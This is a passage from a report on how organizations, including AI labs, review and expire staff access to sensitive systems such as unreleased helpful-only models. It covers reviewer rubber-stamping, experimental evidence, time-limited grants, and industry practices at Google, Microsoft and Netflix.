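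An auditor can use the same logs to find removals that nobody carried out. A successful query after the recorded removal date is strong evidence that the access never ended. An account with no queries after that date may still have access, so the auditor should also check the server's current permissions for accounts that were supposed to lose it.

An auditor who helped design the review or who administers the access system should not run these tests. NIST advises organizations to separate the administration of access controls from that of audits, and ISO/IEC requires impartial auditors. An outside specialist would be more independent but would need access to sensitive logs. Auditors can also keep access after they stop needing it. For the most sensitive material, Gomez and colleagues suggest time limits, monitored sessions and rooms from which nobody can export data.

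Audits also become outdated. Gomez and colleagues say the usual interval between audits is a year for high-risk areas and 12 to 24 months for moderate-risk ones. In that time, an AI company may create whole teams that the auditor never examined. Gomez and colleagues suggest supplementing these audits with automated ones that run continuously. For instance, software could compare decisions to remove access with server permissions every night, but it would have trouble judging whether a researcher's project still requires a model.

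The auditor can conclude only what her evidence supports. Professional standards distinguish "reasonable assurance", which requires sufficient and appropriate evidence, from "limited assurance", which auditors can give when their access is restricted. If she receives only the policy and the signed forms, she could report that the company completed its review on schedule. To give reasonable assurance that the review left only necessary access in place, she would also have to see the logs and permissions and talk to the people doing the work.

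## Why reviewers approve almost everything

Rubber-stamping means approving access without checking whether the holder still needs it. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because a reviewer who confirms 99 of 100 grants may have checked them all and found that 99 are still needed. In *Optimizing Access Recertifications*, a guide for practitioners, Gupta (2025) attributes rubber-stamping to fatigue among reviewers who receive too many requests.

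A high approval rate therefore proves nothing unless someone also knows how many grants were unneeded before the review. Leaving aside mistaken removals, the relationship is simple:

revocation rate = share of grants that holders don't need × share of those that reviewers catch

When a company's review removes 1 percent of its access grants, reviewers may have caught every unneeded grant, or 20 percent of the grants may have been unneeded and reviewers caught one in 20 of those.

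### One grant in eighty

Baumer and colleagues argue that real reviews look more like the bad version. They asked ten specialists in access management what share of grants in mid-sized and large organizations is excessive, and the average answer was 22.8 percent. They also cite a case study by Groll, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling*, where reviewers removed 1.2 percent of grants. If both figures held for the same company, its reviewers would have caught at most one unneeded grant in 18.

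The dissertation *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management* (Groll, 2025) reprints the case study in detail. The company had more than 15,000 employees, and *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM* (Kern, 2026) identifies it as a telecommunications provider. In one of its quarterly reviews, 855 reviewers had to decide on 71,464 grants, about 84 each. They kept 67,116, removed 887 and gave no answer for the other 3,461.

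The 22.8 percent figure is much less reliable. It averages the opinions of ten specialists in Germany whom the researchers found through personal and professional contacts. Six of the ten were consultants, who earn their living from this problem and may see the worst cases. Nobody measured how much unneeded access the telecommunications company had. Groll and his co-authors expected most decisions to be approvals, because most grants are correct. The company also reviewed access every quarter, so earlier reviews may already have removed most of the stale access. If so, the 1.2 percent could be access that had gone stale since the last review. That would be about 5 percent a year, which seems possible.

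Some evidence counts against this charitable reading. The case study's main purpose was to find wrong approvals after a review had ended. The researchers trained a small model on each reviewer's past decisions, then had the models of all the other reviewers vote on each grant. A model's vote counted for more if its reviewer had decided about similar people and permissions. The software flagged an approval when less than 60 percent of the weighted vote favored keeping the grant. The researchers tried this on 36,181 decisions about one large application, using a strict setting so that people could check every result by hand. The software flagged 33 approvals, and experts confirmed that 30 were wrong.

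Some of the 30 concerned two employees who had left the company within the past month. Their manager knew they had left and marked their access for removal. A system administrator, whom nobody had told, reviewed four other grants held by the same two people and approved them all. Other reviewers had apparently pressed the wrong button or decided too quickly.

This method found 30 mistakes among 34,744 approvals, but it could only find mistakes where reviewers of similar grants disagreed. If every reviewer approves a certain permission without scrutiny, the models trained on their decisions will recommend keeping it too. In the first version of the software, the models recommended keeping almost everything, because those reviewers had nearly always approved. The true number of wrong approvals could be anywhere from 30 to thousands.

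The investment bank that Sinclair and colleagues studied cut much more access, which is another reason to doubt that removing 1.2 percent was enough, although some of the bank's cuts were mistakes. Reviewers probably miss a large part of the access they should remove, but nobody has measured both the excess access and the removals in the same organization.

### What makes the task hard

The usual list of difficulties with access reviews comes from Jaferian's thesis, *User-centered design of identity and access management systems*, which is based partly on interviews with 19 security practitioners and a survey of 49. *To authorize or not authorize* lists scale, technical complexity, frequency, human error and exceptional cases. Baumer and colleagues describe technical complexity as a lack of knowledge, and the ten specialists in their study recognized the same five problems in their own work.

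A long list of grants is harder to review when the manager doesn't know which permissions people still use. She can ask, but if each question takes two minutes, 84 grants take almost three hours, and she soon has to do it again. In a survey by Zluri, a software vendor, of 215 people at US companies that run access reviews, 47 percent said they ran them quarterly and another 27 percent monthly. Her own boss rarely judges her on this work. The SecurityWeek opinion piece *Your Line of Business Hates Access Certifications* compares the reviews to making managers check every ticket stub in a theater during the film.

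Legitimate exceptions make privilege creep harder to spot. Someone may hold a permission that doesn't match their job because a colleague is on leave, or because they need it for a training course or a test. A stale permission looks the same. A reviewer who knows that her company makes unrecorded exceptions can reasonably assume that someone had a reason for granting the permission. She is usually right, but the reason may no longer apply.

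None of this explains why reviewers make mistakes mostly in one direction. A tired manager who guessed at random would remove half the list.

### Why keeping access is safer for the reviewer

A manager hears about a wrong removal much sooner than about a wrong approval. Baumer and colleagues point out that she also takes the blame for a wrong removal alone, but shares the blame for a wrong approval with everyone who approved the grant before her. Bartsch and Sasse (2012) argue in *Guiding Decisions on Authorization Policies* that people who make access decisions lean toward business or security depending on their position. Most reviewers are line managers, so they probably lean toward business.

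An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that a manager loses an hour whenever she wrongly removes access, because she has to apologize to the researcher and help restore it. She loses only one minute on average when she wrongly approves access, because an incident is unlikely and one that anyone traces to her is even less likely. If she cares only about her own time, she should remove a grant only when she is more than 98 percent sure that the holder doesn't need it. Based on the specialists' estimate alone, she would be 23 percent sure.

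Checking each grant takes the reviewer more time than it saves her. Finding and removing an unneeded grant saves her a minute, but fewer than one in four are unneeded, so a two-minute check saves her about 14 seconds on average. Approving the whole list unread takes her the least time, even if she believes that almost a quarter of the grants should be removed. The company may have much more at stake, since a forgotten grant to a helpful-only model could do it far more harm than losing a minute of someone's time. Training her to recognize stale access won't change her decision much unless the time she spends or saves also changes.

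Over time, more people also share the blame. By the sixth quarterly review, reviewers have already approved a grant five times. A new manager who removes it is overruling her predecessors, and she may assume from their signatures that someone checked it, though each of them may have assumed the same.

Removing access can also be awkward because it goes against the interests of a real person. A researcher who loses access to the company's strongest model may take it as a judgment on his standing, particularly if the colleagues who sit near him keep theirs. His manager has to work with him the next day, whereas the person who might steal his account is hypothetical.

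Even without these pressures, people tend to leave things as they are, which psychologists call status quo bias. Every decision in an access review is a choice between keeping existing access and changing it. A manager may let an old permission stand even if they would never have approved a new request for it.

The argument about incentives is plausible, but neither Baumer and colleagues nor Bartsch and Sasse measured the consequences real reviewers face for mistakes. An experiment by Baumer and colleagues helps show how people review access without most of these pressures.

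### An experiment with 102 students

Baumer and colleagues treat a review as a classification task in which the reviewer can make two kinds of mistake, keeping a grant the holder doesn't need or removing one the holder does need. They measured how much of the remaining access was excessive and how much of the missing access people should have had. They also calculated "balanced accuracy", the average of the percentage of needed access that people have and the percentage of unneeded access that they don't have. A perfect review would score 100 percent.

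The participants were 102 students at a German university, mostly in business informatics and IT security. Each played the busy head of a marketing department with teams for graphic design, social media and events. They were given a one-page description of what each team did. It included a trainee whose move from graphic design to social media was a typical source of privilege creep. They were also told that excessive access was a security threat, and that missing access could stop people from working until it was restored.

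Each student then reviewed the same 160 grants, half of which were excessive. The researchers randomly divided the students into three groups of 34. In one group, the software selected nothing in advance. In the other two, it had already selected "accept" or "reject" for every grant, and students could change any of these selections.

Students kept 56.1 percent of the grants and should have kept 50 percent. Excessive grants fell from 50 percent of all grants to 21.6 percent of those that remained. Only 2.9 percent of the permissions that people lacked after the review were ones they should have had. This figure makes wrong removals look rarer than they were, because it also counts 232 permissions that nobody had or needed. The reported averages imply that a typical student removed about 61 of the 80 excessive grants and about 9 of the 80 that people needed.

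The last two columns of the table below are worked out in the same way from each group's average removals and balanced accuracy.

| Preset choice | Average time | Average removals | Balanced accuracy | Excessive grants removed, of 80 | Needed grants removed, of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 67.5 | 91.9% | 60 | 8 |
| Accept | 19 minutes | 66.1 | 92.3% | 59 | 7 |
| Reject | 21 minutes | 77.2 | 89.4% | 64 | 13 |

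The number of removals differed significantly between the groups, but accuracy did not. The "reject" preset led to about ten more removals than no preset, and roughly half of those extra removals were mistakes. Because the groups were small, the study had only a 60 percent chance of detecting a medium effect and a 13 percent chance of detecting a small one, so it could have missed a modest difference in accuracy.

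Baumer and colleagues write that the "reject" group removed fewer excessive grants than the group with no preset. They base this on the share of remaining grants that were excessive, which was 22.9 percent in the "reject" group and 21.0 percent in the other. But the average counts show that the "reject" group removed more excessive grants. One student in that group removed all 160 grants, so no share could be calculated for that student, which may have distorted the figure.

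Students kept too much access even though a mistake wouldn't hurt a real colleague or get them blamed. The researchers suggest that status quo bias may explain this. It would also explain why preselecting "accept" changed so little, since the students already knew they were reviewing existing access. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly, and some students may have failed to spot grants that didn't belong.

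The students took 22 minutes on average, or about eight seconds per grant. Across the whole group, slower students were no more accurate than faster ones. But the six who finished in six minutes or less averaged only 77.1 percent balanced accuracy. Leaving every grant in place would have scored 87.2 percent, so on average these six students' reviews made the department's access worse.

The conditions were much easier than in a real company. The students reviewed access in a single sitting, using a page of clear rules that contained all the answers. Half the grants were wrong, so anyone paying attention would soon have found something to remove. The students had little at stake beyond a raffle for a €100 gift card. Two of the four authors worked for Nexis, which sells the review software used in the experiment and would benefit from a finding that better software improves reviews. The authors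 did publish their data and code, and they reported that their own intervention failed to improve accuracy.

Even so, students who knew nothing about the department beforehand caught about three quarters of the excessive access. If the specialists' estimate is even roughly right for the telecommunications company, its experienced managers caught only a small fraction of the excessive access there. People seem able to do this work, but the students had the information they needed and no personal reason to keep any access, and most real reviewers have neither advantage.

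### Remedies and the evidence for them

Practitioners have proposed many ways to improve reviews, but researchers have tested few of them. The most obvious is to give reviewers more information. *To authorize or not authorize* describes a 340-participant test of a new screen meant to show the context of each decision, such as the person's job and access history. Compared with two commercial products, the screen made people more efficient in five of seven tasks, more accurate in one and less accurate in another. Better screens may therefore save time without improving many decisions.

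Gupta recommends showing reviewers when each person requested access, why they wanted it and how recently they used it, but gives no measured results. Usage data seems helpful for finding stale access, since someone who has finished a project will usually stop querying its model. But it does not prove that access is unneeded, and Kern warns that access logs are often unavailable and limited in what they can show. For unreleased models, the original reason for the request may be more useful. If the researcher testing for biological weapons risk wrote "three-week test" on her form, a reviewer who sees that six months later has good reason to ask whether she has finished.

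Smaller batches might reduce fatigue. In the experiment by Baumer and colleagues, students who took longer found the review more frustrating and mentally demanding, but these correlations were weak, and the researchers didn't test shorter reviews. Their specialists liked the idea of grouping related grants, partly because a reviewer could then make one decision for a whole group, such as removing everything held by someone who has left. Splitting 84 grants into four lists of 21 doesn't reduce the total work, and it means the manager gets four reminders instead of one. The manager may ignore them, as one specialist reported that some colleagues set up email filters to hide such messages and never look at them.

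A company can reduce the total work by concentrating on the most dangerous access. *Rethinking User Access Certifications*, published by the IT auditors' association ISACA, suggests reviewing high-risk access quarterly and read-only access yearly. An AI company would need its own ranking, because anyone who can read a model's weights can copy them, so read-only access can be among the most dangerous. Reviewers would still find it just as awkward to remove a colleague's access.

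ISACA also describes software that starts a review when it detects a change in someone's role or permissions. Reviewing only changed grants would save a lot of time but miss most privilege creep, because a grant usually goes stale without changing. ISACA's version reviews everything else at fixed intervals, but managers already rubber-stamp scheduled reviews like these.

Other companies make approval harder. Some disable the "select all" button, according to SecurityWeek, so that managers have to click on every grant. Companies can also require a written reason for keeping each one. A specialist interviewed by Baumer and colleagues had tried this, and one user typed question marks into every box to get past the check. Reasons might work better if someone read them, or if the company required them only for a few sensitive permissions. If reviewers had to name the project and its expected end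 date, software could at least check the answer.

A company can remove access when nobody answers the review. Reviewers at the telecommunications company left almost four times as many grants undecided as they removed, and removing those too would have raised its revocation rate from 1.2 to 6.1 percent. But if the specialists' estimate applied to the 3,461 undecided grants, their holders still needed about 2,700 of them. This rule is reasonable for access that people can get back quickly. Under it, ignoring the review causes the interruptions that the manager wanted to avoid, as automatic expiry does, though she can still prevent them by approving everything.

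### Recommendations from software

Gupta also recommends having AI suggest which grants to remove, but again gives no measured results. Kern (2026) knew of no research that used large language models to find errors in access data or to help reviewers understand it. The closest recent work, *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025), is about smartphone app permissions. It collected 14,682 decisions by users and compared them with the decisions of language models. Some of the models had a short statement of the user's privacy preferences.

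In a staff review, whether someone should have access depends on facts, such as whether a test has ended, while on a phone the owner's preference largely determines whether an app should have access. A language model could look for these facts in project documents and calendars, which a busy manager won't do for 84 grants. If nobody recorded the end of the test, though, the model would have no more information than the manager. A model trained on past reviews would have a worse problem because, like the telecommunications company's first set of models, it would learn from people who approved almost everything.

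Reviewers also have to decide whether to follow a suggestion. Baumer and colleagues explored this by regrouping the students' decisions according to whether the preset choice was right for each grant. Their averages imply about 23 mistakes per 160 grants with right presets, 34 with wrong ones and 28 with none. So right presets helped a little, wrong ones did about as much harm, and students often overruled both. But they had no reason to trust a preset that was the same for all 160 grants. Managers might follow a tool with a good record much more readily, even when it is wrong.

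Some of the specialists worried that if a manager accepts every suggestion without thinking, the person who configured the software has in effect made the decisions, even though the manager's name is on the record. Four of the ten doubted that preset answers would satisfy compliance rules.

Software may be more useful after the review, when it can pick out a few decisions for someone to check again. The method tested at the telecommunications company did this without changing the reviewers' decisions, and 30 of its 33 suggestions were right. Checking so few adds little work for a security team, but the method will still miss any mistake that every reviewer makes.

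### Signs that nobody judged the grants

Unlike Baumer and colleagues, a company cannot calculate how accurate its reviews are, because it has no list of correct decisions. It can look for signs of rubber-stamping, starting with the timestamps an auditor would check. The six fastest students in the study spent about two seconds or less on each grant. Baumer and colleagues suggest setting a time threshold and following up on anyone who falls below it, perhaps by having someone else check their decisions. They advise against automatically discarding fast reviews, since the reviewer may know the team well and accepting everything is sometimes correct.

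Contradictions between reviewers are stronger evidence of a faulty review. If a manager removes all the access she reviews for someone because he has left, and an administrator approves the rest of his access, at least one of them must be wrong. A manager who removes nothing after half her team has moved to new projects should also be asked why, even if she spent an hour on the list.

An auditor can also use grants from a finished project to estimate how much access was unneeded overall. Suppose reviewers removed 10 of 50 such grants, or 20 percent, and 1.2 percent of all the grants on the list. If they notice other unneeded access just as often, about 6 percent of all grants were unneeded. The true share is probably higher, because the end of a whole project is easier to notice than the end of one person's task.

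Reviewers may also know when they have done badly. The students' ratings of their own performance correlated fairly strongly with their accuracy (0.61), and Baumer and colleagues suggest asking real reviewers the same question. The students had nothing to lose by answering honestly, but a manager who admits in a compliance record that she guessed may get into trouble. The company would do better to ask anonymously, or to ask which grants she found hardest to judge.

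### Reviews in a research lab

None of these studies took place at an AI company, so we can only infer how they apply to a research lab. The most important difference is probably that a lab lacks the page of rules the students had. The students could look up what each marketing team did, and each team's work was stable enough to describe in a few lines. A lab could write a similar page about its research teams, but the page would be out of date within weeks, and the lab would have trouble listing in advance which models an open-ended investigation needs.

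Permission names are also less helpful for unreleased models. A reviewer can tell roughly who should have a "Photoshop license", but companies often choose project code names to reveal little, and the people who could explain them may have moved to other teams.

Frequent changes of manager remove the one advantage line managers are supposed to have as reviewers, which is knowing what their staff are working on. If a researcher finishes a test in March and gets a new manager in April, the person who reviews his access in June never saw the test. If she asks whether he still needs the model, he may honestly say he might, because almost any tool could become useful again in research, and she has no basis for disagreeing. She also has a stronger personal reason to approve than a marketing manager would, since locking someone out the night before a launch would be a very visible mistake.

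The list of people who can use a particular helpful-only model may have only 30 names, whereas the telecommunications company's review covered 71,464 grants. The model's owner could ask all 30 people in an afternoon what they are doing with it that week. For a lab's most sensitive access, the number of people is therefore a poor excuse for approving everyone without checking. But the owner has to ask again whenever the projects change, which could be every month in a fast-moving lab.

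## Time-limited grants and the forms of automatic expiry

Under automatic expiry, the access system removes a grant when a set term runs out or another set condition occurs. A periodic review ends access only if a reviewer decides to remove it, so a manager who ignores the review often leaves her team's access in place. With automatic expiry, a researcher who ignores the expiry warning loses access, and the company no longer depends on someone noticing that a test has finished.

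### Five ways for access to end

A time-limited grant has an end date from the day it is approved. Other forms of automatic expiry use a different trigger, or a term so short that the holder has to request access again for every task.

| Form | What ends the access | Who must act to keep it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | A date set at approval | The holder asks and an approver agrees | Work that finishes before the date |
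| Inactivity expiry | A set period without use | The holder, just by using it | A stale grant that somebody still uses |
| Project or team expiry | A record that the project has closed or the holder has left | Whoever maintains that record | Work that ends without changing the record |
| Just-in-time access | The end of one task, or a limit of minutes or hours | The holder asks again for each task | People who can still ask after their need has ended |
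| No standing access | The same limit, for every privileged permission in the system | Every holder, every time | Requests that approvers grant without judging them |

A fixed term limits how long a forgotten grant can remain active after the work ends. A researcher who gets a 30-day grant for a three-week test holds unneeded access for nine days, while a 90-day grant would give her 69 days of it. But someone has to estimate how long the work will take, and research often runs over.

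Inactivity expiry counts from the last use, so nobody has to guess an end date in advance. But a single query restarts the clock. A researcher who has moved to another project may keep using the helpful-only model because it refuses fewer requests, or an old script of his may query it every night. Either way, his grant never expires, even though his work no longer requires it. A thief who occasionally used his account would also keep the grant active. Inactivity expiry would also lock out an on-call safety researcher who needs a model only twice a year.

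Expiry tied to a project suits staff on loan to other teams, provided that someone records when the loan ends. *Dealing With The Access Hoarders In Your Organization*, a post by the research firm Forrester, recommends automatically revoking access for special projects after a set interval, such as two weeks. This is a fixed term, although the access is granted for a project. If access instead ended when the project was closed, it would last through a week's delay to the launch, but everyone would also keep it for as long as nobody closed the project.

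Under just-in-time access, a permission works only during a task. Between tasks, the holder is only "eligible" to request it. Some designs for AI agents shorten the period further, to a single step of a task. But eligibility, like any other grant, can outlast the need for it. The researcher who collected six grants in 18 months could also collect six eligibilities. These are less dangerous if a second person has to approve each use, because a thief using the researcher's account would need that approval too. If the system switches access on whenever someone fills in the form, the thief could do it alone.

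*Enforcing Zero Standing Access*, a Microsoft white paper (Kumar and Shin, 2018), describes a system in which no working account has privileged access by default. Staff request such access when they need it, and it expires after the approved period. This suits an administrator who needs privileged access a few times a month. But a researcher who queries a helpful-only model all day would have to request access every morning, and her approver would soon grant the requests without reading them.

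### One grant from request to lapse

Suppose the researcher who is testing a new model for biological-weapons risk works at a company that puts end dates on access to helpful-only models. On her request form, she states which model she wants, why, and for how long. The test should take three weeks, and she asks for 30 days to allow for delays. Her approver has to judge both the need and the term. The approval stage is a good time to set the term because the approver is already reading her reason and nobody relies on the access yet.

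The access system adds her account to the model's access list with the end date beside it. The server can check that date at every query, or a cleanup program can delete overdue entries every night. Checking at every query is safer, because if the cleanup program breaks and nobody notices, time-limited grants stop expiring. The end date applies only to this entry, so if her team's group also has access to the model, she will still be able to use it on day 31.

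Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management, a system for time-limited roles, emails holders and administrators when a role is within 14 days of expiring and again one day before, according to Microsoft's renewal instructions. Short grants need a later first warning. On a 30-day grant, the 14-day email would arrive on day 16, when a user running a three-week test still has five days left and can't yet tell whether they will need more time.

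If the test runs over, she asks for a renewal. In Microsoft's system, the holder of a role can request an extension, but only a senior administrator can grant it. A useful renewal form would have her state what remains to be done and when it will be finished, since the approver already knows why she wanted the model. If she doesn't reply, her access lapses on day 30. Microsoft keeps expired roles visible for up to 30 days so that people can still renew them, which makes an accidental lapse easy to undo.

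When a grant expires, all the access it gave must also end. In the simplest arrangement, the server checks the access list at every query, so a staff member's first query after the grant expires fails. Many systems instead check the list when she signs in and give her browser or program a token, a piece of data it sends with each query to show that she passed the check. The server accepts the token until it expires, even if she has since been removed from the list.

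Microsoft's identity system issues access tokens that last one hour by default, and it checks the user's permissions again before replacing one. An expired grant could therefore keep working for up to an hour. Browser-based applications are a bigger problem because most of them issue their own session tokens, which the identity system cannot revoke. Some may not send the user back for another check until the session token expires. If that token lasts 30 days and a user with a 30-day grant last signs in on day 29, she keeps her access until day 59.

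If a staff member's grant expires on day 30 but her session token still works, she or someone with her laptop can go on using the model. This is arguably worse than a forgotten grant, which would appear on the list at the next access review. But the list shows that her access has ended, so the reviewer finds nothing to remove.

Keys that she has copied into scripts can cause the same problem. If the server checks only the key, a script that uses it will still have access after her name is removed from the list. Travis McPeak, then a security engineer at Netflix, warned in a conference talk that static keys never expire and have led to many compromises.

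The company can stop access from continuing after a grant expires by making sure that no token or key outlasts its grant, or by having the access system signal applications to end open sessions. Microsoft's version of the second method, continuous access evaluation, works only with applications built to support it. Neither method removes answers a staff member has already saved, which remain readable on an offline laptop. An engineer can test whether access ends by opening a session before a grant expires and sending a query in that session afterwards.

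### Google, Microsoft and Netflix

The best-documented examples of automatic expiry come from large technology companies. They concern administrators and software, not researchers who use unreleased models.

*How Google protects its production services* (Google, 2024) describes how the company limits permanent access to its live systems. Members of a "production role" can read, change or delete the data that the role owns. Under a control called access on demand, engineers are eligible for membership but do not hold it permanently. To become a member, an engineer must give a business reason and get approval from another authorized person. Membership typically lasts less than a day. For sufficiently sensitive services, the reason must refer to an ongoing emergency.

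Google also tries to make these grants unnecessary. Its engineers work through "safe proxies", tools that run a fixed set of commands for them and require a second person's approval before doing anything risky. An AI company could similarly build a tool that gives a helpful-only model a standard set of test questions and returns the scores. Researchers who need only the scores would then have no reason to hold a grant that lets them ask the model anything.

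Two Google engineers, Czapiński and Wolafka (2019), in *Zero Touch Prod*, explained why the number of people with access matters even if all of them are careful. They assumed that each engineer has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a major outage by mistake. In an on-call team of 14, the chance of at least one such outage is

1 − 0.999¹⁴ ≈ 1.4 percent

With 100 teams, or 1,400 engineers, it is

1 − 0.999¹⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 75 percent

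The 0.1 percent is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes the engineers' mistakes are independent, but it also applies to stale access. If a company has 1,400 people on an access list and only 14 of them need the access, most of that risk comes from access that nobody needs.

Czapiński and Wolafka also classified a sample of Google's outage reports and estimated that their approach could have prevented or reduced about 13 percent of the outages in scope. They said the savings were significantly higher than the cost of adopting it. But the estimate covers a whole program of automated changes, safety checks and proxies, of which temporary access is a small part. It is also based on outages, so it doesn't measure how much stale access Google removed.

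*Improving security by protecting elevated-privilege accounts at Microsoft*, first published in 2019, describes the company's just-in-time access, in which administrators switch on extra powers when they need them, normally for four to eight hours. Someone who stole an administrator's smartcard and PIN would still have to get through the request process before the account could do anything. The team that supports Microsoft's locked-down administrator laptops served more than 40,000 administrators, but Microsoft didn't say how many of them used just-in-time access.

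Short activations don't determine who should be allowed to activate a role, and Microsoft still uses reviews for this. It had found few checks on whether administrators who moved within the company kept their old powers, so it introduced a quarterly process in which the administrator, their manager and the role's owner must all approve continued access.

Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management lets customers set many of the rules for temporary access. According to Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management*, a company can limit each activation to between one and 24 hours and can require a reason and an approver. It can also require a support ticket number, but the system doesn't check that the ticket exists. Eligibility, which is the right to activate a role, can have an end date or be permanent. A company could therefore say it uses just-in-time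 access even if hundreds of people there have a permanent right to activate a role without approval.

Microsoft's *September 2024 progress report* (2024) on its security program gives some idea of what builds up without expiry. The company removed 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million inactive tenants, which are separate cloud directories with their own accounts. It now sets strict lifetimes for new test tenants and has cut the life of personal access tokens, which engineers create for their own tools, to seven days. The removal figures come from a cleanup, so they don't measure how well the new lifetimes work.

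Netflix applied inactivity expiry to software. *Interview with Travis McPeak* (Farrow, 2018) describes how the company controlled thousands of possible cloud permissions. Each new application receives a default set of mostly harmless permissions, so most developers never need a security review. Netflix then records which permissions the application uses and, after a while, removes the others. A developer who needs one back gets it after a quick conversation. McPeak explained that Netflix can grant permissions generously because its tool later removes any that the application doesn't use.

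By default, Netflix's publicly available tool *Repokid* does not change roles less than 90 days old, and it waits seven days between scheduling a removal and carrying it out. It also saves earlier versions of each role, so an engineer can restore one if an application breaks. The main difficulty is applications that rarely use a permission they need. Netflix excludes these by name and reviews them by hand. McPeak said there were relatively few such applications. A research lab might have more cases of rarely used but necessary access, since researchers often return to an old model to check a surprising result.

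McPeak argued that this eventually produces perfect least privilege, because the application uses everything it keeps. That is too strong, because an application can use a permission it doesn't need. The usage data also showed only which cloud services an application had used, not which actions it had taken there, as Policy Sentry's *Comparison to other tools* notes, so an application that only read files could keep its permission to delete them.

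The three companies' accounts are good evidence that large organizations can run these systems every day. But none of the companies reported what share of access was stale before and after it introduced expiry, so the accounts are weak evidence of how much privilege creep the systems prevent.

### Why web certificates now expire sooner

Web certificates are a larger example of people choosing expiry because removal worked badly. A certificate is a signed file that lets a browser confirm it has reached the real owner of a web address. The issuer checks who controls the address, signs the file and gives it an end date. Like an access approval, a certificate is correct when it is signed but may become wrong later, for instance if the address changes hands.

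Issuers can revoke a certificate early, and in some circumstances the rules give them 24 hours to do it. The CA/Browser Forum, whose members are certificate issuers and browser makers, explained in *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) why this isn't enough. Issuers don't revoke every problematic certificate, or don't do so on time. Browsers then have to check with a separate service whether a certificate is still good, and that service may be slow or out of reach. The forum called end dates and their enforcement "incredibly reliable". A browser can read the end date in the certificate itself, so it doesn't need a separate service.

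In April 2025 the forum voted to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 47 in stages. Twenty-five issuers voted in favor and five abstained, and all four browser makers that voted were in favor. The first cut, to 200 days, took effect on March 15, 2026, according to DigiCert's *Shortened TLS/SSL Certificate Validity*. The limit falls to 100 days in March 2027 and to 47 in March 2029, according to the security researcher Scott Helme.

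Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, has used 90-day terms since 2015 and also offers six-day ones, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. Its parent organization, ISRG, said when announcing the six-day certificates that they would omit the addresses browsers use to check for revocation. These certificates expire so soon that there is little point in revoking them.

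Shorter terms also create more chances to miss a renewal, and when a website's certificate lapses, browsers warn visitors away. An administrator who now renews by hand once a year would have to renew each site's certificate about eight times a year under the 47-day limit. ISRG says short-lived certificates practically require automation. Its executive director, Josh Aas, argued in 2015, in a passage Helme quotes, that once renewal is automatic, "shorter lifetimes won't be any less convenient than longer ones".

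The argument for end dates also applies fairly well to staff access. A company's server can check its own access list, so it avoids most of the technical problems browsers have with revocation. But someone still has to decide to remove access, and people inside companies are no better at that than certificate issuers.

The argument for renewing certificates automatically applies poorly to staff access, because software can test whether a site still controls its address but usually can't test whether a researcher still needs a helpful-only model. The forum saw a related problem with certificates, because issuers could base a new one on an old check of the address. The ballot therefore cuts the time for which issuers can reuse a check from 398 days to 10. Renewing a researcher's access based on a reason she gave six months ago has the same weakness, and nobody has an automatic check to use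 instead.

### How expiry fails

Frequent expiry can bring back rubber-stamping. If a manager has ten researchers who each hold six grants on 30-day terms, and all the grants are still needed, she would receive about 730 renewal requests a year, or roughly three every working day. She would probably stop reading them. Making removal the default may not improve her judgment, since the "reject" preset did not make students more accurate in the experiment by Baumer and colleagues.

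Unlike a review, automatic expiry can remove forgotten access even when the approver is careless, because a researcher who has finished with a model and forgotten about it is unlikely to ask for a renewal. The remaining risk is that some researchers will renew everything just in case. To limit this, the company can ask for a sentence on what work is left and require each grant to be renewed separately. It can also send the third renewal request for any grant to the model's owner, who did not approve the first two.

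People who choose their own end dates have good reason to pick the latest one available. If the form allows a year, a three-week test can leave 49 weeks of stale access, far more than careful reviews every six months would leave. The company can set a default and a maximum term for each model, and require a second approver to agree to anything longer. The right terms depend on how fast projects change. Eligibility for just-in-time access should also have an end date, because permanent eligibility can outlast the need for it.

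Automatic renewal reduces paperwork but loses most of the benefit of expiry. Kumar and Shin's white paper promotes a system that can approve requests automatically, and suggests that companies start that way and add human approval later for certain tasks. Automatic approval still improves on standing access by recording each request and its reason. But it also approves requests from a thief using a researcher's account, or from a researcher whose project has ended. Automatic renewal makes more sense if the system first checks for evidence of need, such as whether the project is still open and the researcher is still assigned to it. Even then, a person should review the grant after a few renewals, because project records go out of date.

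Any company that relies on approvals needs another way to give staff access when the approval system is down or no approver is available. Engineers call this "break-glass" access. If an ordinary request takes a day and an emergency request takes a minute, staff will start using the emergency route for ordinary requests. Microsoft acknowledges in its progress report that developers and operators tend to work around security rules that make them less productive.

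Czapiński and Wolafka suggest counting how often people use emergency procedures when there is no emergency. For Google's most critical services, a security team checks every grant afterwards. Across its production systems, Google also uses such audits to find improvements that would make future grants unnecessary. An AI company that finds the same researcher using emergency access every week should probably speed up ordinary approvals before disciplining her.

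Bistolfi and colleagues would give emergency accounts only the ability to request temporary access. Several people would have to approve each request, and each use would alert the security team immediately. This design is sound unless the approval system itself has failed. For that case, Google lets one person act alone, using keys stored offline in tamper-resistant hardware, and logs the complete session. Few experiments on an unreleased model are as urgent as getting Google's live systems running again, so a lab could keep an approver on call for its helpful-only models instead of letting one person act alone.

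Automatic expiry can't end one person's access to a shared account. If eight people know the password to a team account, the end date applies to the account, so each of them keeps access for as long as any of them needs it. Inactivity expiry won't help, because one person's use keeps the account active for everyone. Kumar and Shin add that investigators have to piece together several sets of logs to work out who did what. They recommend that people use their own accounts and raise their permissions temporarily. Where a shared account is unavoidable, the company can change its password whenever somebody leaves the team.

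Expiry may encourage key sharing. A researcher whose access lapses at nine in the evening can wait for an approver or borrow a colleague's key. If he borrows the key, he keeps access past his end date and the log attributes his use to the colleague. A fast way to restore recently lapsed grants, like the one Netflix has for its applications, makes borrowing less tempting.

Researchers probably worry most that their access will expire in the middle of a long run. Suppose a ten-day evaluation queries the model under the researcher's own account, and her grant expires on the seventh day. The remaining queries will fail. Poorly written code might record each failed query as a refusal by the model, which would make the model look safer than it is. A training run that loses access to its data or storage may stop and leave hundreds of expensive chips idle.

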